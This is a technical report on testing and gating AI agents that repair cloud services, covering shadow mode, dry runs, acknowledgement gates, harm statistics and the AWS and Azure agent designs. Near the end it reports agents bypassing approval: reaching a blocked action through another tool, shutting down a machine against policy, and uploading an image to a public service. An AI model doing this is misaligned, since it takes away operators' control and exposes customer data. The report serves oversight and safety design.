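A more careful plan for web-4 has four steps. The agent stops sending it new requests, waits for open requests to finish, restarts it, and starts sending it requests again. In shadow mode, the agent never carries out the first step, so web-4 is still serving customers when the planner reaches the restart, and the restart's precondition is false.

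How much a shadow record can capture depends on how the agent plans. Malik's planning agent writes the whole plan before execution begins, so a log could hold all four steps and the state each one assumes. Yang and colleagues' Observer chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If its Executor were switched off, a record of its plan would be reliable only up to the first change. Even in Malik's system, the execution agent adapts to intermediate results, and a shadow period doesn't test that ability.

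Developers can simulate the missing steps by giving the planner an edited view of the service in which web-4 no longer receives requests. This works when a step has a predictable result, but less well for the restart, because web-4's memory use afterwards depends on a fault that nobody has yet identified. Errors also accumulate. If each simulated result is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the three results that the fourth step depends on are all right only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

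Some plans use a repair as a test. For example, an engineer might restart web-4 and roll back its software only if its memory use climbs again. A simulation can't predict whether it will climb unless the simulation's designers already know the cause.

The agent can also carry out the plan in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the service. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) argues that a diagnosis drawn from telemetry doesn't show how a particular action will affect the services that depend on its target, and that the system must check this in a sandbox. The sandbox has to contain the action's effects and make them reversible. The agent could run all four steps for web-4 there, but the sandbox would need realistic traffic to reproduce the leak.

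The cautious approach is to treat only the first step as a real prediction and label the others as conditional. If the operator takes the first step by hand, the change appears in the planner's telemetry, and the planner can propose the next step from the actual state of the service.

### What a dry run checks

Kubernetes can partly test a proposed action on the live platform. A client can mark a request to create, change or delete something as a dry run. Kubernetes then processes the request normally but doesn't save the result. It fills in default values, checks the format and runs its admission controllers, which can alter or refuse a request. The reply shows the object that Kubernetes would have saved, although generated values such as names and network addresses will probably differ in the real request.

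On Kubernetes, an operator can restart an instance by deleting it and letting the platform start a replacement. A dry run of the deletion can show that web-4 exists, that the requester is allowed to delete it and that no rule forbids the deletion. It can't show that the replacement will start, that its memory use will stay low or that the other five instances can handle the traffic in the meantime. If the agent had picked a healthy instance by mistake, the dry run would still have passed.

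A dry run can also fail when nothing is wrong with the proposed action, because the checks can have side effects of their own. Kubernetes' developers had to review the built-in admission controllers for this problem, and their design proposal, *KEP-576*, lists those for resource quotas and event rates among the ones that might be affected. Organisations can also add their own controllers. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the platform processes a dry run only if these explicitly declare that they have no side effects during one. A refusal may therefore be due to an old add-on that lacks this declaration.

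The more serious difficulty is that Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a dry run as for the real request, so a planner with read-only credentials can't run one. Giving the planner write permission would remove the main protection of shadow mode.

A small separate program could hold the permission and add the dry-run mark to every request. Safety would again depend on code, but only on a few lines that the language model can't change. Kubernetes also passes the mark to an organisation's own admission controllers, so administrators could write a controller that rejects any unmarked request from this program. The alternative is to skip dry runs, as in the record for web-4, and discover permission errors in acknowledgement mode.

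### Older tools that decide without enforcing

Cloud engineers already use several tools that can make decisions without acting on them.

| Tool and setting | What it computes | What it withholds | Where the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical Pod Autoscaler, "Off" | How much memory and processor time a program needs | The change | A status field |
| Gatekeeper, "dryrun" | Which requests break a rule | The refusal | A status field and, optionally, a log |
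| AWS WAF, "Count" | Which web requests match a rule | The rule's action, such as a block | Metrics, logs and sampled requests |

The closest precedent for a remediation agent in shadow mode is the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which adjusts the resources that Kubernetes reserves for a program. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes a recommender that calculates the right amounts and two other components that apply them. In "Off" mode, the recommender keeps working, but its recommendations don't affect running programs. Microsoft advises new users to start with this mode in their production cluster. Repetition causes less trouble for the autoscaler than for a remediation agent, because the autoscaler states a desired amount in a single field instead of issuing a command each time. The drawback is that users have to save its recommendations separately if they want a history.

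Gatekeeper is a policy engine that checks requests to Kubernetes against an organisation's rules and, by default, refuses any that break them. According to Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations*, Gatekeeper's "dryrun" setting lists violations without refusing anything, and "warn" also tells the requester about them immediately. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends either setting for testing new rules. The feedback from "warn" is useful, but people may change their requests in response, much as an operator might act differently after seeing an agent's diagnosis. Unlike a Kubernetes dry run, Gatekeeper's "dryrun" lets the request take effect.

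AWS WAF is a firewall that filters web requests. AWS recommends testing new rules in a staging environment and then in count mode on production traffic. Blocking a request ends its evaluation, but counting it lets later rules examine it too, so AWS warns that count mode generally produces more matches than normal operation. An agent in shadow mode makes extra proposals for much the same reason, since its decisions don't stop anything. Count mode also has a side effect, because its rules still attach labels to requests and other rules can act on those labels.

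These tools show that it is normal to introduce software by running it without enforcement. But they make much narrower decisions than a remediation agent does. A firewall rule can check thousands of separate requests in a day, while an agent may encounter only a few serious incidents in a month.

The tools also differ in what happens when they don't enforce a decision. With the autoscaler set to "Off", running programs stay as they are, but with Gatekeeper or the firewall, the request goes through. Fatmi's *Faramesh* has a shadow mode that works like the latter, in which the gate records a decision on each action but lets the action proceed. Its other modes are inline blocking, which checks each action immediately before execution; deferred approval, which resembles acknowledgement mode; and auto-promotion, in which policy gradually changes denials into permits.

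This mode tests the gate, while the agent may be fully active. An action the gate would have denied could presumably still run, although this is hard to reconcile with Fatmi's rule that nothing executes without a permit. A team that turned on this mode expecting the agent to do nothing could end up with no effective gate on it.

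## What can a shadow period show, and what can it not?

A shadow log records what the agent would have done, how soon and how consistently, but it doesn't show whether the proposed repairs would have worked, because nobody carried them out.

### Measuring the agent against the operator

Suppose a team runs an agent in shadow mode for 12 weeks, during which 60 incidents need a repair. The agent proposes a repair for 45 of them. In 9 others it detects a fault but abstains, reporting that it has too little evidence to choose a repair. It misses the remaining 6. It also proposes 5 repairs when nothing is wrong, for a total of 50 proposals. Reviewers later judge 33 of these correct, 4 harmful, and 13 useless but harmless.

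| Measure | How the team calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the operator | Proposals that match the operator's repair, out of incidents with a proposal | 27 of 45, or 60% |
| Judged correct | Proposals that reviewers expect would have fixed the fault safely, out of all proposals | 33 of 50, or 66% |
| Judged harmful | Proposals that reviewers expect would have made things worse, out of all proposals | 4 of 50, or 8% |
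| Missed incidents | Incidents in which the agent logged "no action", out of all incidents | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Abstentions | Incidents in which the agent declined to choose, out of all incidents | 9 of 60, or 15% |
| Time gained | Median time from the agent's first correct proposal to the operator's successful repair | 7 minutes |

The share judged harmful estimates *p*, the chance of a harmful action in the earlier model of when approval is worth the wait. An agent can easily inflate the share judged correct by attempting only the simple incidents. Zhao and colleagues therefore want teams to report both attempted and eligible cases. Here the agent was right in 66% of its proposals but in only 55% of the incidents. The survey counts abstaining and handing over to a person as the correct outcome when the evidence can't establish the cause.

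Agreement is the easiest measure to collect because software can compute much of it, but the team has to decide what counts as a match. An operator who restarts a program and then rolls back its release has tried two repairs, and perhaps only the second worked. Agreement also means little if the agent can read the operators' chat during the incident, since it may then propose what an engineer has just suggested.

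For web-4, the agent proposed a restart at 14:05, nine and a half minutes before the operator carried it out at 14:14:30. Automatic mode could have saved about that much time, and acknowledgement mode somewhat less, if the restart had worked equally well earlier.

In shadow mode, the agent and the operator work on the same incident, which is an advantage over many other comparisons of speed. *Agentic Observability* (2026), a report on triaging alerts at Adobe, used the 72 most recent manual cases before the agent's launch as its baseline, so it compared cases from different periods. In its example, the agent searched the logs in 30 to 45 seconds, while an engineer needed 5 to 8 minutes. *Diviner* (2026), on an agent that investigates infrastructure faults, reports that incidents ended about 52% sooner with the agent's help in groups for which experts had written custom workflows, and 0 to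 10% sooner in other groups. The paper cautions that differences in staffing or in the mix of incidents may explain part of this.

### Settling disagreements

If the agreement rate is 60%, the agent may still have been right in some of the other 40% of incidents. Two different repairs can both work, and the operator may have tried the wrong thing first. The operator may also have had information that the telemetry didn't record, such as a colleague's report of a bad release.

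Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the closest published comparison of this kind in *ActionNex*. They replayed the records of eight real outages at Microsoft Azure to an agent that recommends the next step, and compared its 361 recommendations with 447 human actions, including communication and coordination as well as repairs. About 71% of the recommendations matched a human action, and the agent recommended 53% to 55% of the human actions, depending on which list the researchers used. They considered most of the unmatched recommendations operationally reasonable, so counting every mismatch as an error would have understated the agent's quality. The matches are also uncertain, because a language model judged them and the fuller list of human actions included some that people may have discussed but never carried out.

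For each disagreement, reviewers need to judge separately whether the proposal was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and whether it would have restored the service. The answers can differ, since Clark and colleagues found that repairs often worked even after a wrong diagnosis. Knowing how the incident ended also makes it hard to judge what was reasonable beforehand. The team can reduce this bias by showing reviewers only the evidence from before the proposal and hiding which repair came from the agent. Two reviewers should work independently, and the team should allow and report verdicts of "cannot tell".

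Agreements also need checking. In the example, two of the 27 matching proposals were useless because the operator and the agent both chose to restart a program that had not caused the fault. Zhao and colleagues add that an expert may accept a recommendation because the cited records look familiar, even though the agent never collected the evidence against it. Reviewers should therefore be able to search the telemetry themselves.

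Teams may also disagree about what success means. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes software that chooses which outside company should deliver text messages containing login codes. During the shadow stage, team members found that they defined success differently. A provider might accept a message that never arrived, or a user might receive the message but not complete the login. For a remediation agent, the team might have to choose between a lower error rate and an empty queue as its measure of success. It should choose the measure and set its rules for excluding incidents before it reads the results.

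### The repair that nobody made

Reviewers can judge a proposal, but they can't observe its result. If the agent proposed a restart, but the operator rolled back the release and the service recovered, the log contains only the outcome of the rollback. The restart might have worked sooner, done nothing or corrupted data, so an expert who marks it "correct" is making a prediction.

When the operator independently makes the repair that the agent proposed, the team can see whether it worked, although the operator may have acted several minutes after the proposal. These cases are useful but unrepresentative, because operators and agents are most likely to agree on familiar faults with obvious repairs. A high success rate in these cases is therefore weak evidence of how the agent's repairs would work in the harder incidents where it and the operator differ.

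The operator's repairs can also distort the agent's record. If an operator fixes a fault in five minutes, before a slower agent has finished investigating, the log records a miss for the agent. An operator's mistake can also prolong an incident that the agent would have ended, or create a second one that the agent would never have faced.

Some faults appear only when the agent's actions feed back into the service. The message-routing software scored each provider and switched when another scored sufficiently higher than the current one. After it went live, an incident review identified a risk that traffic would swing back and forth between providers, and the team raised the required lead from 2.0 to 3.5 points. The software moved no traffic in shadow mode, so it couldn't have caused this then.

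### Estimating the missing outcomes

Statisticians have a partial remedy for missing outcomes, known as off-policy evaluation. It uses the results of decisions made by one policy, here the operators' habits, to estimate how another policy would have performed. The standard method is the inverse-propensity estimate:

V̂(π) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*a*ᵢ = π(*x*ᵢ)] · *r*ᵢ / μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

- *n* is the number of logged incidents, and the sum runs over all of them.
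- *x*ᵢ is the context of incident *i*, meaning the evidence available when the operator decided.
- *a*ᵢ is the action the operator took.
- π(*x*ᵢ) is the action the agent proposed in that context.
- 1[*a*ᵢ = π(*x*ᵢ)] equals 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.
- *r*ᵢ is the reward, for example 1 if the service recovered within ten minutes and 0 if it didn't.
- μ(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the operators would choose *a*ᵢ in that context.
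- V̂(π) is the estimated average reward if the agent's proposals had been carried out.

Suppose operators handle 100 incidents with the same symptoms and choose at random, restarting the program 80% of the time and rolling back the release 20% of the time. The agent would always roll back. Operators rolled back 20 times, and the service recovered in 15 of those cases. Each recovery counts as 1/0.2, or 5, because each rollback represents five incidents. The 80 restarts count as zero because the agent would not have chosen them, so its estimated recovery rate is 15 × 5 / 100, or 75%.

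The method fails if operators never take the agent's action. Every term in the sum is then zero, and so is the estimate, however good the agent is. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that such an estimate also has zero variance, so it looks precise. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward of the actions missing from the log. If rollbacks would have worked 90% of the time and nobody tried one, the estimate is 90 percentage points too low. A team can fill the gap with predicted outcomes, but the accuracy of the result then depends on those predictions. The team can also limit its claims to actions that operators sometimes take, but this excludes any repair they would never have thought of.

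Unknown probabilities cause a less obvious error. Operators who restart a server don't record how likely they were to do so. The team can estimate this from past frequencies, but the estimate is valid only if the log contains everything that influenced the choice. Suppose the release caused only 20 of the 100 incidents, and the operators rolled back in those 20 because a colleague had warned them by phone. The log would still show 15 recoveries in 20 rollbacks, giving an estimate of 75%. But the agent would have rolled back in all 100 incidents, including the 80 that the release didn't cause, so its real success rate would have been about 15%.

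Even knowing the probability that operators would choose the agent's action doesn't help much if that probability is very small. If it is 1%, each success counts as 100, and the estimate depends on a handful of incidents. For plans of several steps, the probabilities multiply, so operators match the agent's whole plan even less often.

Microsoft has made the method work for the narrow decision of how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies the Azure system that sets this wait at one to ten minutes. A ten-minute wait also shows what shorter waits would have achieved, because the log records whether and when the machine recovered. But logs from a policy that never waits more than three minutes can't be used to evaluate a wait of four. In one test, an estimate of a policy's performance from logs limited in this way was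 off by 9%, and collecting more data didn't remove the error.

Azure solved this by randomising. At the time of the study, the system waited the full ten minutes in 35% of its decisions so that the data stayed usable. An earlier Azure paper, *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018), describes choosing between waiting times with the equivalent of a coin toss and then comparing the downtime that followed.

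Few operators would accept a randomly chosen repair during an outage, although a team might allow a random choice between two repairs it considers equally safe. Azure also had far more data, about 13,500 of these events in two months. The method also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the results of later ones, which is reasonable for reboots of separate machines, but a rollback changes the whole service for every incident that follows. For most remediation agents, the estimate is therefore more useful for checking what the log can support than for measuring success rates. If operators rarely or never take the action the agent proposes, the log contains almost no evidence about it, and the team will need a sandbox or a limited live trial.

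### How many cases are enough?

Even if reviewers judge every proposal correctly, a short trial leaves the rate of harm uncertain. If 4 of 50 proposals are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 2% to 19%. A trial with no harmful proposals would also leave the rate uncertain.

If each case independently has a chance *p* of being harmful, the chance that *n* cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials, where the same problem arises. The table applies the formula to a service with five suitable incidents a week.

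| Independent cases, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 14 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11.5 years |

These are upper limits, so the true rate of harmful proposals may be much lower. The 1% in the third row means that an agent with a true rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of producing 300 cases with no harmful proposals. One harmful proposal among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

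*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of three to plan tests of agents that configure networks. Its pilot found no damage to other services with any of the several kinds of interface it gave the agents. But each experiment had only 4 to 20 runs per interface, and even 20 clean runs are compatible with damage in up to 14% of cases. The paper attributes the lack of damage to the isolation between customers' networks rather than to the agents.

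How many cases a team needs depends on the action. In the earlier model with a perfect reviewer, approval stopped being worth its delay once fewer than 4% of proposals were harmful, and 74 clean cases are enough to put the upper bound on the harmful share below that. The threshold was 80% for the easily reversed restart, which needs only two clean cases, and 1.3% for the deletion, which needs about 225. Few services delete databases often enough to supply that many. Cases from one action class can't simply be counted toward another, so the 60 incidents in a twelve-week trial may provide only ten cases for each of six kinds of repair.

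Separate 95% bounds for each class don't provide a joint 95% guarantee, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). With ten independent classes, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To set a 1% bound for each class and keep that overall chance at 5%, the team would need about 530 clean cases per class instead of 300.

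The bound also depends on how well reviewers recognise harmful proposals. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting its report that there was none. No harm can occur in a shadow trial, so reviewers have to predict it. If they recognise only half of the harmful proposals, the bound after 300 apparently clean cases rises from 1% to 2%.

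A clean record provides hardly any evidence about very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two AI models, one that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to give no harmful answers in 520 tests, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish them.

### Repeated alerts and rare disasters

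All these figures assume that cases are independent, but alerts from a cloud service often aren't. One fault can set off alerts in every component that depends on the faulty one, and an unrepaired fault, like the one on web-4, leads the agent to keep making proposals. Suppose a log holds 300 harmless proposals from 30 faults, ten from each. If the agent gives the same answer throughout a fault, the team has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is about 10%, not 1%.

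If proposals for the same fault vary somewhat, the effective number of cases is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Here *n* is the total number of proposals, *m* is the number per fault, and ρ is the correlation between proposals for the same fault, from 0 for unrelated proposals to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 proposals are equivalent to about 55 independent cases. The simplest safeguard is to count each fault once.

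Separate faults can also be related. Claude kept misdiagnosing lost caches for Palcuie, so a trial full of them would mostly have measured that one weakness.

Severe incidents are often too rare to occur during the trial. If a certain kind of outage happens once every two years on average, a twelve-week trial has about an 11% chance of including one. The team would have to run the trial for six years to have a 95% chance. A clean shadow record therefore applies to the ordinary incidents that happened during the trial. It provides almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a regional power failure or a corrupted database, where a wrong repair could do the most damage. The team has to rely on past records and simulations for those incidents.

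### The evaluation ladder

Zhao and colleagues arrange these sources of evidence in five levels. Tests at higher levels are closer to real operation and carry more risk.

| Rung | What the agent works on | What a good result supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static data | A fixed set of labelled records | The agent can analyse evidence that someone has already collected | Whether it can find the evidence itself |
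| Replay | Records of real past incidents | It can handle a realistic mix of incidents | How it would do without hindsight in the records, and what its repairs would change |
| Sandbox | A running test system with injected faults | Its tools and repairs work under controlled conditions | Whether real faults resemble the injected ones |
| Shadow | Live incidents, without permission to change anything | It makes sensible proposals from live data, and in time | Whether those proposals would have worked |
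| Limited production | Live incidents, with a few reversible actions | Those actions restore the service at that scale | Other actions, and the same actions at a larger scale |

Under the survey's rule, no claim about an agent may go beyond the highest rung on which the agent has been evaluated. Doing well in shadow mode shows that an agent has good judgement on live incidents, but not that it shortens outages.

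Higher rungs also don't replace lower ones. This matters most for sandbox and shadow tests, because a sandbox shows the real outcomes of repairs but only for artificial faults, while a shadow period provides real faults but no outcomes. If an agent proposes a rollback in a live incident and has successfully carried out similar rollbacks in a sandbox, the evidence for it is stronger than either test could provide alone. That evidence is still incomplete, since the sandbox may lack whatever made the live incident difficult.

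On a separate scale of evidence, Zhao and colleagues put shadow workflows in the same grade as user studies and deployed tools. They say evidence in this grade shows that people use a system, not that outcomes improved. But a shadow period in which operators never see the proposals can't show that people would use them either.

### Published shadow trials

Few shadow trials of operations agents have been published, and no public study seems to report how many harmful repairs a remediation agent proposed in shadow mode on a live service. More broadly, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a system.

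The most carefully documented trial tested a monitor rather than a remediation agent. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that checks another AI agent's output for plausible-looking failures. On its first day in shadow mode, it wrongly flagged star ratings as suspicious repetition in about ten sources of content. The developers fixed this the same day. In live use, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The planned 26-day shadow period then passed without an alarm.

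Shadow mode is best at exposing systematic mistakes that appear as soon as software runs on real data, as it did on the first day. The 26 quiet days are weaker evidence. If the days were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a false alarm would be about 11%. Since the monitor raised no alarms, the period can't show that it would have caught a real failure.

The message-routing team published three representative records from its shadow stage. In one, with no incident under way, the new software chose the same provider as the existing system. In the other two, the provider in use was failing and the software recommended a different one. The team doesn't present these records as a complete production experiment. The records show that the software would have switched away from a failing provider, but not that the messages would then have been delivered.

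Trials in which engineers see an agent's advice give some idea of how large a trial is practical. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed one team of eight on-call engineers through two eight-week phases. The engineers took weekly turns, so each would normally have been on call once per phase. A difference between the phases could therefore partly reflect who happened to be on call in the hardest week.

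*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025), which tested its agents on a single simulated incident, suggests an even shorter shadow pilot of two to four weeks. That may be long enough to find broken data feeds and recurring false alarms. But at five incidents a week, it would produce only 10 to 20 cases. Even if none of the proposals were harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 26% with 10 cases and 14% with 20.

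## What does an acknowledgement gate check, and when does it fail?

Acknowledgement mode lets the team see whether approved repairs work, which is the largest gap in a shadow log. The gate has to ensure that the executor does exactly what the operator approved, and only while the reasons for approving it still hold. Software can enforce both conditions reliably, but it can't ensure that a tired engineer reads the request before approving it.

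### What the operator sees

Suppose the gate is in acknowledgement mode and the planner proposes restarting web-4 at 14:05. The instance will run out of memory in about 12 minutes. The gate checks that the proposal's fields are valid and that the other five instances are healthy, then sends the operator a request.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security design for agents on Kubernetes, Narasimha (2026) wants such a request to show who asked for the change, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which compares the object before and after the change. A diff helps with a configuration change, but a restart leaves the configuration almost as it was. For web-4, the operator needs to know that the restart temporarily removes about 17% of capacity, that open requests get 30 seconds to finish, and that nobody can undo it.

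The choice of evidence also matters. In an example from Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent responds to a memory alert at 3:47 in the morning. It proposes restarting the application, with buttons to "Approve" or "Deny", and gives three reasons: memory has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has released a new version recently, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. All three reasons favour the restart, and the message includes no other possible causes or missing measurements, though the shadow record for web-4 included both. An operator who relies on this message can check whether the argument is plausible, but not whether the agent has left something out.

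### Who may approve

If anyone who can talk to the agent can also approve its actions, a junior employee can use it to make changes that the company wouldn't let them make by hand. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions acts for someone who lacks them. Microsoft's rule is that the system may narrow a user's authority but the agent must never widen it.

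Azure SRE Agent has three roles. According to Microsoft's *User roles*, readers can look at the agent's work, standard users can also request actions, and only administrators can approve them. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a typical hand-off, in which the agent drafts a repair that it can't yet execute and a manager with the administrator role approves it. One person therefore requests the change and another approves it. But if the engineer on call at night is only a standard user, someone has to wake an administrator to approve the repair.

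A sample assistant from Microsoft instead stores the requested action and shows a preview. A separate part of the program executes the action only after the same signed-in person confirms it. This prevents anyone else from confirming the request, but it doesn't require a second person to review the action.

The gate should also record who approved each action. AWS's *What's new*, the release notes for its operations agent, says customers can trace every approval and action to an operator in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity. A useful record would also include when the operator opened the request and when they approved it, since a three-second gap suggests they didn't read it.

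### Tying the approval to one action

Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and makes it expire. If the planner changes the target or a parameter, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies, so an approval to restart web-4 can't be used to restart web-5. An operator's edit to a proposal should also void any earlier approval, because the edited version is a new action that the gate has to check again.

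A hash alone would let the executor use one approval twice, since a second restart of web-4 with the same arguments has the same hash. Each approval should therefore work only once. The hash also covers the action but not the evidence for it, so if web-4 recovers by itself, the hash still matches even though the restart is no longer needed.

The gate therefore has to check the conditions again just before execution. In this example, the longest gap is between gathering the evidence at 14:05 and receiving the operator's answer, which might come at 14:11. The executor may add more delay if it is busy or if another change has locked the target.

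| What happens after 14:05 | How the gate notices | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The planner shortens the wait for open requests from 30 seconds to none | The hash is different | Asks for a new approval |
| web-4 crashes and restarts by itself | The run number is no longer 9f3c | Cancels the restart |
| web-2 fails, so a restart would leave four of six instances | The precondition is false | Holds the restart and tells the operator |
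| The operator approves at 14:40 | The request has expired | Asks again with current evidence |
| A network fault delivers the approval twice | The approval has already been used | Ignores the second copy |

An out-of-date check of this kind set off the AWS database failure of October 2025. Even a recheck leaves a short gap before the command runs, so the safest design puts the condition in the command. For web-4, the executor would send the platform a command to restart only run 9f3c, and the platform would reject it if that run had ended.

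Credentials can enforce the same limits outside the gate. In Microsoft's design for Azure SRE Agent, the agent's tools receive a single-use placeholder instead of a real credential. The placeholder works only for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation. A proxy, which all outgoing requests pass through, checks these conditions and then adds a short-lived credential to the request. An attacker who manipulates the planner therefore can't use the approval of one change to make another.

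These checks cover only actions that pass through the gate. Microsoft's engineers recently closed a gap that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool. Earlier, the agent had mistakenly shut down a virtual machine, also bypassing the approval policy. The engineers warn that an agent can often reach the same result in three different ways. For example, if an operator refuses the restart of web-4, the planner might propose scaling the service down to five instances and then back up to six. The effect could be much the same, but the hash would be different. A gate that compares only commands would treat this as a new request, so it should at least show the operator that they have just refused a change to the same target.

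### When nobody answers

A request needs one time limit for the operator's answer and another for using the approval. The limit for the answer depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. For web-4, it should end by 14:17, when the instance is likely to run out of memory. The limit for using the approval can be short, because an approved repair should normally run within seconds.

If the operator doesn't answer in time, the gate can either refuse the action or allow it. Only refusing counts as acknowledgement mode, because allowing the action would let a repair run while the operator is asleep.

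The better rule for an unanswered request depends on the action. Let *s* be the share of proposals that would fix the fault, and *B* the number of minutes saved by acting now instead of waiting for a person. As before, *p* is the share of proposals that are harmful and *H* the minutes that a harmful one adds. Going ahead shortens outages on average if

*s* · *B* > *p* · *H*.

In the invented shadow trial, reviewers judged 66% of proposals correct and 8% harmful. If waiting for someone to wake up takes 45 minutes, going ahead without an answer saves an average of about 30 minutes per request (0.66 × 45). If a harmful restart is easily reversed and adds only 15 minutes, the expected harm is 1.2 minutes (0.08 × 15), so going ahead is clearly better. If a harmful deletion takes 30 hours to recover from, the expected harm is 144 minutes (0.08 × 1,800), so the gate should block it.

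If an action adds 300 minutes when it goes wrong, the expected harm at the estimated failure rate of 8% is 24 minutes, and going ahead seems slightly better. At 19%, the upper end of the confidence interval, the expected harm is 57 minutes, and refusing would be better. Refusing is therefore the sensible default until the team has a more precise rate for that class of action.

Refusing by default still leaves the service broken, so the gate should call the next person when a request expires. It should also log the request as expired, not rejected, because nobody has judged the proposal.

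Paging software can make this problem worse. In Microsoft's 3:47 example, the agent acknowledges the alert in PagerDuty, a paging service, before it investigates and asks for approval. That normally stops the calls, so if the first engineer has slept through the alert, the approval request may wait in a chat window that nobody is reading. A team can avoid this by sending the approval request as a separate page, or by letting the agent acknowledge an alert only when it can also repair the fault.

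### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and drafts repairs, could originally only read customers' systems. On 25 August 2026, AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent create or change resources at an operator's request. They are off by default. To enable them, a customer must give the agent a role (a set of AWS permissions) and then switch the feature on.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) tested the feature three days later and quoted AWS's guide to it. The role sets the upper limit on what the agent can do. An operator must approve each write, and AWS then issues temporary credentials with a session policy that limits them to the approved operation and resources. The agent can do only what both the role and the session policy allow.

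This second limit matters because the first can be very wide. AWS's ready-made role policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), permits almost every action on every resource. The exceptions are nine groups of services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, for which it permits only a few read-only requests. Takayama found this rather broad compared with AWS's careful limits on what the agent could read.

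According to the guide, the agent composes the session policy itself. AWS restricts it to a list of supported actions, so an action outside the list can't run even if the role permits it and the operator approves. Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources, because AWS wants operators to do that with their own credentials. It also won't change permission boundaries, which limit what a role can be allowed to do, or hand a role to another service, since that could indirectly extend its own access.

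Takayama tested the agent on two prepared faults. In one, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and planned to restore the rule, but the plan failed because that operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered after the agent added the route. The tests show that the approval step and the list both work in a simple case, but the fixed list also blocked a repair that would probably have worked. Takayama didn't change the system between approval and execution, so the tests don't show whether the agent would detect that an approved repair was out of date.

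AWS has since extended the feature. On 14 October it published a corrected template for the role, so that directed actions "no longer fail at credential time". Presumably, some customers had approved repairs that the agent then couldn't carry out. A shadow period can't reveal this kind of fault.

AWS's *Document history* lists two further changes. On 20 November AWS expanded directed actions in five outside products, including GitHub and PagerDuty. On 2 December it added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it and reversing its changes. No entry up to that date removes the approval requirement. The feature page for the product, now called AWS Ops Agent, still says that nothing in a repair plan runs until the operator approves. It also says that the agent checks whether each action is safe just before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone.

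AWS doesn't apply this rule to all its agents. Its FinOps Agent, which manages cloud spending, can create tickets without asking first when they are part of a scheduled or event-based automation. AWS's *Agent guardrail control* explains that the customer authorises these actions in advance by setting up the automation. The looser rule is reasonable because a misplaced ticket does much less damage than a wrong network route.

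### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's agent gives customers more choice, which makes it harder to tell when a person has to approve something. In 2025, Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* described read-only, review, and autonomous modes. In read-only mode, the agent could inspect applications and advise the operator. This wasn't a shadow mode, because the operator saw the advice and could act on it.

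As of 2026, Microsoft's page on run modes lists only review and autonomous modes, although its page on repairs still recommends a read-only mode for agents that only monitor. A team can get much the same result as read-only mode by withholding write permissions from the agent.

A new agent starts in review mode, but that setting applies only where a customer hasn't chosen a more specific one. Customers also write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular kinds of incident, and these default to autonomous mode. A team could therefore see "Review" in the agent's general settings while its response plans run without approval. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, so customers have to change the response plans' default to follow its advice.

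Review mode also leaves some actions unreviewed. The approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. These actions can cause harm. In one of Microsoft's tests, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The image was test data, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's screenshot. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reviewing a request.

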